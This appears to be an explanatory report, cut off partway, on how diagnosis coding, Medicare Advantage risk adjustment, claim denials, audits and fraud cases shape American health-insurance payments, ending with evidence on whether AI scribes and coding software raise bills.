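# Automated upcoding and automated claim denial in American health insurance

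## How do codes and coverage decisions settle what a hospital, doctor or insurer is paid?

American hospitals and doctors earn most of their income by sending bills, known as claims, to their patients' insurers. A claim describes the patient's illnesses and care in standard codes, which largely determine the price. The insurer then decides whether to pay, and how much. Hospitals and clinics now use artificial intelligence to draft notes and propose codes, and insurers use it to help decide which treatments and claims to approve. Insurers complain that the coding tools inflate bills, while doctors and patients complain that the review tools block care and payments that insurance should cover.

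"Provider" here means a hospital, clinic or clinician that bills for treating patients. "Insurer" means a company that pays for care or manages payment for an employer or for Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled people. The government pays providers directly in traditional Medicare, while in Medicare Advantage it pays private plans a monthly sum for each member and the plans pay the providers. Medicare Advantage covered 55 percent of eligible people in 2025 and cost $494 billion in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2025), a primer from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

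### From the doctor's note to the bill

When a 74-year-old woman with traditional Medicare goes into the hospital with pneumonia, for example, doctors and nurses write down what they find and what they do. After she leaves, a coder translates the record into codes. One is the principal diagnosis, the main problem that required the stay. The hospital can add up to 24 secondary diagnoses, for conditions she already had or developed during the stay, and up to 25 procedures, as MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025) explains.

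A rule-based program called the grouper then sorts the stay into a diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category that sets a fixed payment. According to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the grouper uses the reported codes and a few facts such as age, sex and how the patient left the hospital. It does not use the patient's chart, so if the hospital reports a condition the patient never had, the grouper will price the stay as if the condition were real.

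Each DRG has a weight, which reflects how costly such stays usually are, and Medicare multiplies the weight by a base rate. In fiscal year 2026 the base was $6,753 for running costs plus $524 for capital, before adjustments for local wages and extra money for hospitals that train doctors or treat many poor patients. Call it $7,000. Pneumonia has three DRGs, and with the 2026 weights in Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital*, a table of federal pricing variables, the sums come out like this:

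| Most serious secondary diagnosis on the claim | DRG | Weight | Weight × $7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None that counts as a complication | 195 | 0.6285 | about $4,400 |
| A minor complication | 194 | 0.8059 | about $5,600 |
| A major complication | 193 | 1.3144 | about $9,200 |

Suppose the coder finds high blood pressure in the woman's record. Adding that code doesn't change the payment, because ordinary high blood pressure does not count as a complication. An asthma attack counts as a minor complication and raises the payment for the stay from $4,400 to $5,600. If the record also supports acute respiratory failure, a major complication, the payment rises to $9,200. That one code adds about $3,600, though the hospital may not have treated the patient any differently after adding it.

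The most serious secondary diagnosis generally sets the severity level for the whole stay, so one code can change the payment substantially, while a second major complication would add nothing more. *Trend Toward More Expensive Inpatient Hospital Stays in Medicare Emerged Before COVID-19* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2021) describes a hospital that reported pneumonia with 24 secondary diagnoses, only one of which was a major complication. Medicare paid $8,500, about $2,800 more than it would have paid without that code. In fiscal year 2019, 54 percent of the stays that hospitals billed at the highest severity reached that level because of a single diagnosis.

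The payment is the same whether the woman stays three days or six, with exceptions for some transfers and extremely expensive cases. Congress wanted to discourage hospitals from keeping patients longer than necessary. But a hospital can still earn more by listing more diagnoses. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, explains that private insurers also mostly use DRGs for hospital stays. Payment therefore works the same way for younger patients, though at different prices.

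### Office visits

Clinicians bill office visits on a simpler scale, from level 1 to level 5, based on how complex the medical decisions were or how long the visit took. For an existing patient, Medicare's national payment in 2026 is $95 at level 3 and $136 at level 4, according to a fee table from the eye doctors' society AAO (2026).

A clinician who bills a thousand visits a year at level 4 instead of level 3 collects about $40 more per visit, or about $40,000 a year. Choosing between the two levels takes judgment, and the doctor's note is the main evidence for the choice. If a doctor weighs three drug interactions but writes only "continue current medication," the note offers little support for the higher level.

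### Review, denial and appeal

If the woman with pneumonia instead belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, the hospital's claim goes to a private insurer. The insurer can pay the claim, refuse it, or downcode it, which means paying it at a lower level than the hospital billed. A reviewer might decide that her oxygen readings do not amount to acute respiratory failure, remove that code and pay for DRG 194. At the round prices above, the hospital would get $5,600 instead of $9,200.

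The insurer can also intervene earlier. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, distinguishes reviews by their timing. In prior authorization, the insurer decides before treatment whether the plan covers it. Concurrent review takes place while the patient is still receiving care, for example when an insurer decides whether another week in a nursing home is necessary. Retrospective review takes place after the care, when only payment remains to be settled. Many of these decisions depend on "medical necessity", meaning whether this particular patient needs the treatment. Others are administrative, such as whether the policy excludes the service altogether.

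A patient may go without treatment if the insurer refuses in advance to cover it. A refusal after treatment usually leads to a dispute over the bill, and the patient may have to pay part of it.

Someone who disagrees with a denial can appeal, first to the insurer. People with private coverage can then ask for an external review by a body independent of the plan. Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, have their own appeal rules. State oversight is patchy because most workers with insurance through their job are in plans that the employer funds itself, and a federal law, ERISA, shields those plans from most state insurance rules. A state law on how insurers may use AI to review claims therefore probably does not protect these workers.

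KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients or their providers appealed only 11.5 percent of denied Medicare Advantage requests that year, and that insurers reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials at least in part. Figures for 2025 cover only the largest insurers, which denied 12 percent of standard Medicare Advantage requests, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*. *Where prior authorization stands*, in the trade publication Becker's, gives an overturn rate of 67 percent from the same analysis. The lower overturn rate is not good evidence that denials have become more accurate, because the two years cover different sets of insurers.

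These overturn rates don't measure how often denials are wrong. People presumably appeal the cases they expect to win, and an appeal may succeed because the doctor finally sent a missing test result. On the other hand, nearly nine in ten denials in 2024 were never appealed, and some of those would surely have been overturned. Traditional Medicare denies requests too. It requires prior authorization for far fewer services than private insurers do, but it refused 22.9 percent of the requests it received in 2024.

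### How Medicare Advantage insurers earn their money

In Medicare Advantage, an insurer that pays for care also collects payments from the government, and it has the opposite incentives when it is the one being paid.

Each plan submits a bid for covering an average member, and Medicare compares the bid with a local benchmark to set a monthly base payment. It then adjusts that payment for each member using a risk score based on age, sex, recorded diagnoses and some other traits, such as disability. Medicare pays the plan more for a member with diabetes and heart failure on file than for a healthy member of the same age. Without the adjustment, plans would lose money on sick people and try to avoid them.

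The monthly payment does not depend on how much care the member then uses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Advantage (MA)* (2026), the plan bears the loss if its members' care costs more than expected and generally keeps the savings if it costs less. An insurer paid this way gains when its members' records make them look sicker and when it spends less on treating them.

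### Three contests under one name

People who write about an AI "arms race" in health insurance often run together disputes that have different parties and different stakes.

Providers try to raise the price of care through the diagnosis-related groups (DRGs) and visit levels they bill, and insurers try to lower it through audits, downcoding and denials. More codes increase what the insurer pays the provider. When the patient has traditional Medicare, the government is the insurer.

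Medicare Advantage insurers and the government have opposing interests in risk scores, because more diagnosis codes mean higher payments to the insurer at taxpayers' expense. The government tries to limit these payments through audits and changes to the payment formula. The doctor who recorded the diagnosis may receive none of the extra money.

Patients and insurers dispute whether the patient gets a treatment or has to pay for it. These disputes depend less on codes than on medical need and the wording of the policy. The patient and the doctor are usually on the same side, but not always, because a patient who owes a share of the bill has no reason to want a higher visit level.

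The same diagnosis code can raise both what a Medicare Advantage insurer pays and what it receives. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025), a paper on AI scribes (software that listens to a visit and drafts the note), points out that a plan's spending rises with the services providers bill, while its revenue rises with its members' risk scores. If the hospital codes a major complication for the woman with pneumonia, her Medicare Advantage insurer owes more for this stay. If the risk model counts the same condition, the insurer may receive more for her next year. The insurer therefore has a reason to dispute the code on the hospital's claim and, unlike an employer's plan, a reason to want it in her record.

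Some plans share their Medicare revenue with medical groups. Dai and colleagues note that the doctors in these groups also profit from higher risk scores, which makes provider and insurer partners in that respect.

### Why more codes need not mean upcoding

Upcoding means recording a higher-paying diagnosis or service level that the patient's condition or care does not support. Coding intensity is a broader, more neutral term for the number and severity of codes recorded for comparable patients, whether or not the codes are correct. MedPAC (2025) uses it for the tendency of the same person to receive more diagnosis codes in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare. Under-coding means leaving something true out of the record. According to Dai and colleagues, it is common because busy clinicians omit long-standing conditions, understate how hard a decision was, or skip detail that the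 coding rules require.

Malnutrition can be both overcoded and undercoded. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Overbilled Medicare $1 Billion by Incorrectly Assigning Severe Malnutrition Diagnosis Codes* (2020) reports that only 27 of 200 audited hospital claims with a severe malnutrition code were correct. In 164 of the others, the hospital should have used a code for a different form of malnutrition or no malnutrition code. Yet a documentation specialist who responded to that audit in ICD10monitor's *The OIG is Coming for your Malnutrition MCCs* described a hospital with the reverse problem, where patients were malnourished and nobody had recorded it. Malnutrition codes would rise whether a hospital fixed this omission or started to cheat, so nobody could tell which had happened from the count alone.

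The national figures are similarly ambiguous. Between fiscal years 2014 and 2019, the number of Medicare stays at the highest severity rose by almost 20 percent, while the average length of those stays fell from 6.9 to 6.4 days. The HHS Office of Inspector General argued that sicker patients should stay longer, so billing practices were the more likely cause. The American Hospital Association objected that the analysis ignored the growing complexity of care (HFMA, 2021). CMS declined to adopt the recommended reviews of suspect stays and said that more work was needed to tell which changes were upcoding. The length-of-stay argument has some force, but hospitals may also have become better at sending sick people home sooner. The Inspector General did not compare these stays with their medical charts, so the trend is a reason to suspect upcoding but does not prove it.

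Codes are better tested against something the coder does not control. An auditor can compare the chart with clinical criteria, or a researcher can check whether treatment rose along with the diagnosis. Wennberg and colleagues compared diagnoses of anaemia after childbirth with blood transfusions, and found that the codes became more common from 2022 to 2025 while transfusions hardly increased. The difference may reflect a change in coding rather than in patients' health, but mild anaemia needs no transfusion, and the Blue Cross insurers behind the study have a financial interest because they pay these bills.

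Extra diagnosis codes raise Medicare Advantage payments whether they result from fuller coding or false coding. The available data often can't separate these causes, according to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). Even an accurate diagnosis costs the government money if it would have gone unrecorded in traditional Medicare, whose spending sets the scale for payments. The distinction matters less for the budget than for a fraud case or a doctor whose claim an insurer has downcoded, where the dispute is about whether the coding was accurate.

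These practices predate AI. Human coders searched charts and laboratory results for billable diagnoses long before language models could, and severity rose from 2014 to 2019 while they were doing this work. Hospitals have also long used pop-up reminders in electronic records to prompt doctors to add diagnoses that raise risk scores. Insurers had nurses and doctors review files, and KFF notes that health care administration has used decision trees and other rule-based algorithms for some time.

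## What do Medicare Advantage insurers gain by recording more diagnoses?

The risk score that scales Medicare's payment for each Medicare Advantage member starts as a sum of points for the member's traits and diagnoses. The average person in traditional Medicare scores 1.00. CMS makes two adjustments before it multiplies the score by the plan's base rate. It divides every score by a normalization factor, which keeps the average at 1.00 as the years pass, and it takes off 5.9 percent to offset the plans' higher coding intensity:

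payment = base rate × (points ÷ normalization factor) × (1 − 0.059)

Suppose a member would score 1.00 in traditional Medicare but scores 1.10 in a plan that records more of her conditions. The 5.9 percent cut lowers her score to 1.10 × 0.941, or about 1.035. At a base rate of $12,000 a year, Medicare pays the plan about $12,420 for her. If the plan coded her exactly as traditional Medicare would, her score after the cut would be 0.941 and the plan would get about $11,290. The cut recovers most of the extra money on average, but it barely weakens the incentive, because the plan still gets 94 percent of the full payment for each added diagnosis.

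KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) uses the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. His age and sex give him 0.396 points, and his two illnesses bring the total to 1.034. After both adjustments, his plan receives $10,943. If a chart review finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, he gains 0.186 points and the plan receives $12,911, or 18 percent more. The plan receives the increase whether or not anyone treats the obesity.

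Only some diagnosis codes raise a plan's payment. CMS sorts diagnoses into categories of related illness, and when a member has several grades of one disease, only the most severe counts. MedPAC estimates that an additional category, among the 20 most common, is worth about $3,400 a year on average. The diagnosis must come from a hospital stay, an outpatient visit or a face-to-face appointment (video counts), and the medical record must support it. Diagnoses from one year set the payment for the next, so a plan must record even a lifelong illness every year to keep being paid for it.

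Traditional Medicare pays doctors mostly for procedures, so they have little reason to list every condition, but CMS calculates the point values from their claims. When those doctors leave a chronic illness off a claim, the cost of treating it is attributed to the patient's age and other diagnoses, and the points for those are set too high. A Medicare Advantage plan that records every condition collects the inflated points plus the points for the illness those doctors left out.

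Some of this money reaches members. When a plan bids below the local benchmark, Medicare returns part of the difference as a "rebate", which the plan must spend mainly on extras such as dental cover or lower charges. A higher average risk score raises the plan's benchmark and so its rebate. In MedPAC's illustration, two plans each expect to spend $900 a month on the same people. The plan with an average score of 0.97 gets a rebate of $15 per member, and the plan that has raised its score to 1.03 through coding gets $52. A third plan with the top quality rating and a score of 0.97 gets $49, so in this example a plan gains slightly more from coding than from quality. Scott Sarran, a MedPAC commissioner quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, called the incentives to game the system "irresistible".

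### Where the extra diagnoses come from

An insurer can look for unrecorded diagnoses in data it already holds. A member who fills insulin prescriptions but has no diabetes code is an obvious candidate. Some plans send the doctor a form listing the conditions they suspect and ask for confirmation. Some of these plans pay for each completed form or each diagnosis. Insurers that own medical practices can put more pressure on doctors. MedPAC describes a company that reportedly compared its physician groups on a dashboard of chronic conditions and offered bonuses.

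Practice ownership seems to matter a good deal. Meyers and colleagues (2025), in a working paper that MedPAC cites, followed patients whose primary care doctors joined corporate practices, many of which accept a share of the plan's revenue in place of fees. The patients' risk scores rose by 25 percent within two years and 35 percent within five. They did not use more care, and risk scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise either. If the doctors had been finding and treating neglected illness, one would expect at least the prescriptions to change. Better management might have kept some patients out of hospital, but that would not explain why the prescription-based scores did not rise.

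In a chart review, the insurer or its contractor reads records of past visits and looks for diagnoses missing from the claims the insurer received. Diagnoses can be missing for innocent reasons, such as claim forms with too few spaces. MedPAC found that chart reviews of 2022 records identified 33.2 million payment categories, and that for 9.0 million of them no other record of a visit or hospital stay that year supported the diagnosis. Those 9.0 million brought plans about $24 billion in 2023.

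A health risk assessment is a questionnaire about the member's health, sometimes with an examination, done at an annual check-up or during a home visit that the plan arranges. Assessments were the only source for 5.7 million categories in 2022, worth about $15 billion the next year. Home visits produced only about a fifth of that money, though they get much of the criticism. Discovering heart disease at a check-up is useful, but MedPAC objects to paying for a condition when no doctor or hospital then treats it during the year.

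Chart reviews and assessments together accounted for about $34 billion, or about half of the whole coding difference in 2023. This is less than the sum of their separate totals, presumably because some diagnoses are counted in both. Jacobs (2024), in *Health Affairs*, found similar results for 2016 to 2021, including the upward trend.

There is little evidence on how much AI contributes to this. MedPAC, citing 2020 documents from Blue Health Intelligence and the UnitedHealth subsidiary Optum, reports that some plans and vendors use AI to pick out the charts most likely to yield revenue. KFF also mentions AI tools in chart review. Neither organization estimates how much money the software adds. The 2023 payments were based on diagnoses from 2022, before language models were widely used, so these sums mostly reflect older search software and the nurses and medical assistants whom plans paid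 to read charts. Cheap language models could make it worthwhile to read every chart, including those unlikely to yield a new code, but the payment data do not yet show whether that has happened.

### What it costs Medicare

In March 2026 MedPAC projected that Medicare would spend $76 billion more on Medicare Advantage members this year than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. Coding explains less than a third of the difference:

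| Part of the estimate for 2026 | Effect on payments | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Before selection and coding | −1 percent | −$3 billion |
| Favorable selection | +11 percent | +$57 billion |
| Coding, after the 5.9 percent cut | +4 percent | +$22 billion |
| Total | +14 percent | +$76 billion |

"Favorable selection" means that plans attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict, even before the plans manage their care or add any codes. For example, two people may have the same diagnoses, but one rarely goes to the doctor. To estimate the effect, MedPAC compares what people spent before switching out of traditional Medicare with what their scores predicted, then extends the result to other members. *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* (2026), which uses plans' own records of care, arrives at a different estimate, possibly because switchers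 differ from other members. A dispute over the $57 billion does not affect the $22 billion, because MedPAC estimates the two separately.

To estimate the effect of coding on risk scores, MedPAC compares groups in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare with the same mix of age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and residence in an institution. It assumes that such groups are equally sick on average and attributes any remaining difference in risk scores to coding. The weakness of this method is that plan members might be sicker than their demographics suggest.

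Laboratory results provide a partial check on recorded diagnoses. Oseran and colleagues (2025), whose work MedPAC summarises, used test results and medical records and found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare. But in the data that determine payment, Kronick and colleagues (2025) found that obesity was recorded 96 percent more often among Medicare Advantage members, and moderate (stage 3) kidney disease 56 percent more often. Diabetes, however, was more common in Medicare Advantage even in the laboratory data.

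In *Upcoding*, the economists Geruso and Layton (2020) avoided the problem of comparing members with non-members by studying everyone on Medicare in a county together. When healthy people move from traditional Medicare to a private plan, the average health of each group may change, but the county's average does not. If the county's average recorded risk rises as more people join plans, the most likely reason is that plans record more diagnoses for the same people. According to MedPAC, Geruso and Layton found that risk scores grew about 6 percent faster than in traditional Medicare in the first year after someone joined a plan, and about 2 percent faster in the second. Their method would give misleading results if a county's population got sicker just as plans expanded there. But it relies on quite different assumptions from MedPAC's and also shows a substantial coding effect.

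Coding varies widely between insurers. Among the ten largest in 2024, it ranged from about 8 percent below the level of traditional Medicare to about 20 percent above it. Insurers covering 16 percent of members coded so lightly that they lost more from the across-the-board cut than they gained from coding. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025) estimated what each of 193 insurers gained. The total for 2021 was $33 billion, of which UnitedHealth Group received 42 percent, according to a summary by AJMC (2025), a managed-care journal. UnitedHealth is the largest insurer in the programme, but its risk scores were also well above the industry average. MedPAC's estimate for the same year is $21 billion, so the dollar amounts depend heavily on the method.

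### Why CMS officials got a lower number

Four CMS officials, Albanese, Aramanda, Brooks and Klomp, published a much smaller estimate in *An updated analysis of coding pattern differences in Medicare advantage* (2026). They found that coding would inflate payments by only 1.5 to 2 percent after the 5.9 percent cut. Buck (2026) soon cited this estimate in *MedPAC*, a memo for the pro-industry Better Medicare Alliance, contrasting it with a MedPAC figure of 10 percent and arguing that MedPAC's methods have major flaws.

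That comparison mixes two payment systems. The 10 percent figure is for 2022 under the risk model Medicare used that year. The officials estimated what 2022 would have looked like under V28, the stricter model that CMS phased in from 2024 to 2026. The USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) points out that the officials and MedPAC agree on about 10 percent under the model in force in 2022. One of its two authors, Paul Ginsburg, is a former vice chair of MedPAC, but the point is easy to verify because the officials used MedPAC's method.

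The fair comparison is between the officials' estimate of 1.5 to 2 percent for 2022 and MedPAC's 4 percent for 2026, both under V28. Most of the remaining gap comes from the four years between them. MedPAC assumes that the coding difference grows by 0.7 percentage points a year, which over four years would raise the officials' estimate to a little over 4 percent.

The officials also assumed that insurers would not change their behaviour. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, note that the calculation probably overstates what V28 achieves, since insurers can shift their effort to diagnoses that still raise their payments. MedPAC's number is also uncertain, because it is a projection from 2024 data. MedPAC has just cut its estimate of the coding difference for 2025 (before the 5.9 percent adjustment) from 16 percent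 to 12 percent, partly because the recent growth rate was less than half of what it had assumed.

### Changing the formula

Medicare has corrected for coding since 2010, which is probably the longest record of what happens when a payer tries to offset it. CMS first cut every plan's risk scores by 3.41 percent. Congress later set a minimum cut, which rose from about 4.9 percent in 2014 to 5.9 percent in 2018. CMS is allowed to cut more but never has. Between 2014 and 2016, it also phased in a risk model that left out some of the diagnoses that plans coded unusually often, which narrowed the coding difference by about 2.5 percentage points.

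By 2016 the difference remaining after the cut had fallen to 2 percent, worth about $4 billion a year. It then grew again, reaching 10 percent in 2023 and costing Medicare $38 billion that year. The government had reduced the reward for particular diagnoses, but plans still earned more by recording the others.

MedPAC calculates that a larger uniform cut, of 9.3 percent, would cancel the average coding difference in 2026, but it would penalize insurers that code lightly and still leave the heaviest coders ahead. V28 is more selective. It dropped about 2,000 diagnosis codes that were especially open to strategic use, including those for angina, a type of chest pain that plans coded far more often than traditional Medicare did. It also gives all three grades of diabetes the same value, so changing a patient's diagnosis from plain diabetes to diabetes with complications no longer raises the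 payment.

V28 has worked well so far. MedPAC calculates that in 2024 the difference before the 5.9 percent cut would have been about 18 percent under the old model and about 9 percent under V28. The heaviest coders generally lost most. Insurers that coded 20 to 25 percent above traditional Medicare lost 11.5 points on average, while those 5 to 10 percent above lost 5. But the effect varied even among insurers with similar coding levels. Three that had coded between 14.5 and 14.9 percent above traditional Medicare ended up at 0.5, 8.6 and 11.8 percent, presumably because they had relied on different diagnoses. *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers* (Marr, Ryan and Meyers, 2026) also reports wide variation between insurers, using data from 2021.

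Insurers may yet adapt to V28. MedPAC expected them to offset some of its effect in the first year. They did not, but this is weak evidence that they can't, because risk scores for 2024 use diagnoses from 2023, before V28 affected any payments. After the previous model change, MedPAC found that coding grew faster than usual between 2014 and 2015. Data for 2025 and 2026 will be a better test.

Insurers had warned that lower payments would lead them to cut members' benefits. According to KFF, benefit cuts and higher charges equaled 17 to 24 percent of the expected payment reduction in V28's first two years, and insurers absorbed the rest. Average rebates reached a record in 2026 because plans lowered their bids. Even so, CMS postponed its proposal to update the model with newer data for 2027. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments* (2026) explains that the delay was meant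 to give insurers more time to adjust to V28.

CMS did go ahead with a rule on chart reviews. From 2027 it will ignore diagnoses from "unlinked" reviews, which the insurer has not tied to a particular visit. The agency expects this to lower average payments by 1.5 percent. Jacobs estimated that unlinked reviews added 1.8 percent to average risk scores in 2021. In a comment letter to CMS, Fiedler (2026) notes that the agency therefore seems to assume insurers will recover only a small part of the loss.

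That may be optimistic, because an insurer can get around the rule by finding the visit at which the doctor noted the condition and linking the review to it. According to KFF, only about a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added in 2022 were unlinked. Some of the most common ones, such as vascular disease, had already lost much of their value under V28. But if an insurer has to name a visit, an auditor has something to check.

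### Checking the charts

CMS also audits plans by comparing submitted diagnoses with medical records, a process it calls risk-adjustment data validation. An audit can recover money only for codes that the record does not support. Accurate codes pass even if they would not have been recorded in traditional Medicare, so perfect audits would still not recover all of MedPAC's $22 billion.

Audits have been limited. CMS audited 37 contracts for payments made in 2007 and recovered $13.7 million. It did not audit payments for the next three years. Kaiser Health News obtained preliminary results of 90 audits for 2011 to 2013 through a records request, and 71 of them showed net overpayments. An audit usually examined 201 members of a contract, and CMS could reclaim money only for those members, so a plan with tens of thousands of members risked little.

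In 2023 CMS adopted a rule that let it apply the error rate in a sample to the whole group sampled, starting with payments for 2018. In the same rule, CMS refused to give insurers an allowance known as the fee-for-service adjuster. Insurers argue that the traditional Medicare claims used to set the point values also contain unsupported diagnoses, so CMS recovers too much if it takes back the payment for every unsupported code. The insurer Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule because of how CMS had made it, including its change of justification between the draft and the final version. CMS appealed.

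The agency has kept expanding the audits. It selected 58 contracts for the 2018 payment year and 355 for 2019, and in May 2025 it promised to audit every eligible contract, using more human coders and "enhanced technology". On 16 November 2026 it proposed new audit rules that it thinks could bring in about $9 billion for each payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). That would be several hundred times what the 2007 audits recovered. Comments close on 19 January 2027. Given what happened to the last rule, the $9 billion is best treated as a goal.

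If audits remain scarce, it matters which plans CMS audits, and the number of diagnoses is a poor guide. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, show why with a simple model. Each plan chooses the diagnosis rate *x* that maximises *x* − λ(*x* − *d*)², where *d* is the true rate of illness among its members and λ measures the plan's reluctance to exaggerate. The best choice is *d* + 1/(2λ), so the rate depends on both how ill the members are and how reluctant the plan is to exaggerate.

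A plan with few scruples (λ = 10) and healthy members (*d* = 5 percent) reports 10 percent, double the true rate. A more careful plan (λ = 30) with sicker members (*d* = 12 percent) reports about 13.7 percent. An auditor who sees only the reported rates would target the more careful plan. The true rate is unknown in practice, so nobody can calculate exactly how much either plan exaggerates.

Chang and colleagues prove that one can still rank the plans by estimating what each would have reported for the same kind of member. This works only if the data capture every relevant difference between the plans' members, and insurance records may well not. Chang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) have since ranked real contracts this way in *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage*, using data on people who switched from traditional Medicare.

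### Fraud cases

The False Claims Act lets the government, or a whistleblower acting for it, recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly submits false claims. In Medicare Advantage, the typical accusation is that an insurer searched charts for codes to add while ignoring evidence that codes it had already submitted were wrong.

Benjamin Poehling, a former UnitedHealth employee, began a lawsuit against the company that the Justice Department joined in 2017. The government's central claim was that UnitedHealth kept more than $2 billion for diagnoses that its own chart reviewers had not found in the records. In March 2025 a special master, appointed by the court to assess the evidence, recommended a ruling for UnitedHealth, reasoning that a reviewer's failure to list a diagnosis did not prove the diagnosis was false. The recommendation does not bind the judge, but it shows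 a serious difficulty for the government, which may have to prove its case chart by chart. The Justice Department brought a similar suit against Anthem, now called Elevance, in 2020.

In January 2026, Kaiser Permanente affiliates agreed to pay $556 million, without admitting liability, to settle allegations that they had pressed doctors to add diagnoses to patients' records after visits, sometimes months later. Kaiser's risk scores were below the industry average in 2021, so an insurer can evidently face accusations about particular codes even when its average score is low.

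Smaller settlements have become frequent, and they involve other companies as well as insurers. In December 2024 a health plan in western New York and the chief executive of its analytics arm agreed to pay up to $100 million over allegedly exaggerated or nonexistent conditions, according to ABC News' *In Settling Fraud Case, N.Y. Medicare Advantage Insurer, CEO Will Pay* (2024). In June 2026 two health assessment firms and the founder of one of them settled for $56.5 million over allegedly false diagnoses sent to insurers, according to Law360's *DOJ Inks $56.5M Deal In Whistleblower Medicare Fraud Suits*. In August the primary care group Complete Health settled for $14 million over three years of allegedly false codes, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Complete Health to pay $14M to settle Medicare Advantage fraud allegations*.

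The insurer Independence Blue Cross followed in October with a $22.5 million settlement over allegations that it failed to withdraw inaccurate codes from 2017 to 2021 (Gleeson, 2026, *Independence Blue Cross to pay $22.5M in Medicare Advantage inaccurate diagnoses allegations*). All the settlements described here, though large for the companies involved, add up to less than $800 million over two years. MedPAC estimates that coding will bring plans $22 billion in 2026 alone, and much of that may come from accurate diagnoses.

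## Do AI scribes and coding tools raise bills without more care?

For years, insurers have searched charts for unrecorded diagnoses, and hospitals and doctors now have software that does similar work on their own bills. AI scribes write the notes that justify a bill, and coding AI reads the patient's record and proposes what to bill for. Either can raise a bill legitimately, because busy doctors leave a lot out of their own notes.

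### How a scribe writes the note

The doctor starts a recording on a phone or computer and talks to the patient as usual. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) describes how the scribe sold by Abridge, which more than 150 American health systems have installed, processes the recording. Speech recognition software transcribes it word for word. A language model turns the transcript into a note with the usual parts: the patient's account of the illness, the examination, and the doctor's assessment and plan. The model also draws on the existing record, including notes from earlier visits and diagnoses already on file.

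Other software compares the draft with the transcript and flags statements that the conversation does not support. It rates each one by how far it departs from the transcript and how much harm it could do, then corrects it, deletes it or dismisses the flag as a false alarm. The doctor reads, edits and signs the draft, and can highlight any phrase to see the words it is based on. In Abridge's internal tests, the speech recognition got 12.7 percent of words wrong but recognized 97 percent of medical terms, and the checking software caught 97 percent of invented statements.

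Those checks catch things nobody said, but they do not show whether a condition the doctor mentioned was serious enough to affect the bill.

A doctor who used to weigh three drug interactions and then write "continue current medication" may now get a note from an AI scribe that lists all three. The fuller note can support billing the same visit at level 4 instead of level 3, for which Medicare pays about $40 more. Some scribes also suggest billing codes, according to *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, a study by the health data company Trilliant Health.

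Aslim and colleagues found that doctors left 80 to 90 percent of the software's text unchanged in the notes they kept, and that this share rose over their first year with the tool. The drafts may be good, but doctors may also be checking them less closely as they get used to the tool.

### How coding AI finds a diagnosis

Coding AI matters most for hospital stays, where one extra diagnosis can move the whole stay into a higher-paying diagnosis-related group (DRG). Wennberg and colleagues, in their analysis for the Blue Cross insurers, describe software that scans notes, laboratory results and the patient's list of known problems, and proposes additional diagnoses or a more severe combination of codes. Scribes help this software by giving it longer and more specific notes.

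Suppose a woman gives birth by caesarean and loses some blood. Her haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, falls from 12 to 9 grams per decilitre. The staff repeat the test and send her home with iron tablets, but nobody writes the word "anaemia". The hospital can't bill for an abnormal test result alone. Under national coding guidelines, a doctor has to document the condition, and it must have mattered to her care, for example because the staff monitored or treated it. So the software flags the low value and prompts the doctor to say whether she had anaemia from blood loss. If the doctor agrees, a coder adds the diagnosis, or the software adds it where the hospital allows this. The diagnosis counts as a complication, which raises the payment.

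The diagnosis in this example is arguably correct. But a repeated blood test can be enough to count as monitoring, so the rules allow many diagnoses that made almost no difference to the patient.

Hospitals have long employed documentation specialists who send doctors the same kind of question. Specialists have to choose which charts to read, whereas software can check every laboratory value of every patient. Vendors advertise the software as a way to raise revenue. Wennberg and colleagues cite one scribe company that claims its product brings in an extra $13,000 per clinician a year, and a coding AI company that promises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent. These sales claims show why a hospital's finance department might want the tools, but they are not good evidence of what the tools achieve.

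### Office visits

The study by Aslim and colleagues has the strongest design. They followed 1,868 physicians in a six-hospital academic health network that gave doctors access to the Abridge scribe at different times between May 2024 and November 2025. The doctors did not know in advance when they would get access. The economists compared how each doctor's work changed after getting access with the change among doctors who were still waiting. Anything that affected everyone at once, such as a new coding rule, should cancel out. The two groups had also followed parallel trends before either had access, which makes the comparison more believable.

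The paper measures output in work relative value units, the points Medicare assigns to a doctor's labour, which often determine the doctor's bonus. A level 3 visit with an existing patient earns 1.30 units and a level 5 visit earns 2.80. After getting access to the tool, doctors spent less time writing notes. They saw five or six more patients a month, billed about three more visits at level 4 or 5, and produced about 35 more units. The paper calls this an increase of about 20 percent, although 35 units on the stated average of 226.8 is closer to 15 percent.

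If the scribe frees a doctor to see six more people a month, an insurer that pays for those visits is paying for additional care.

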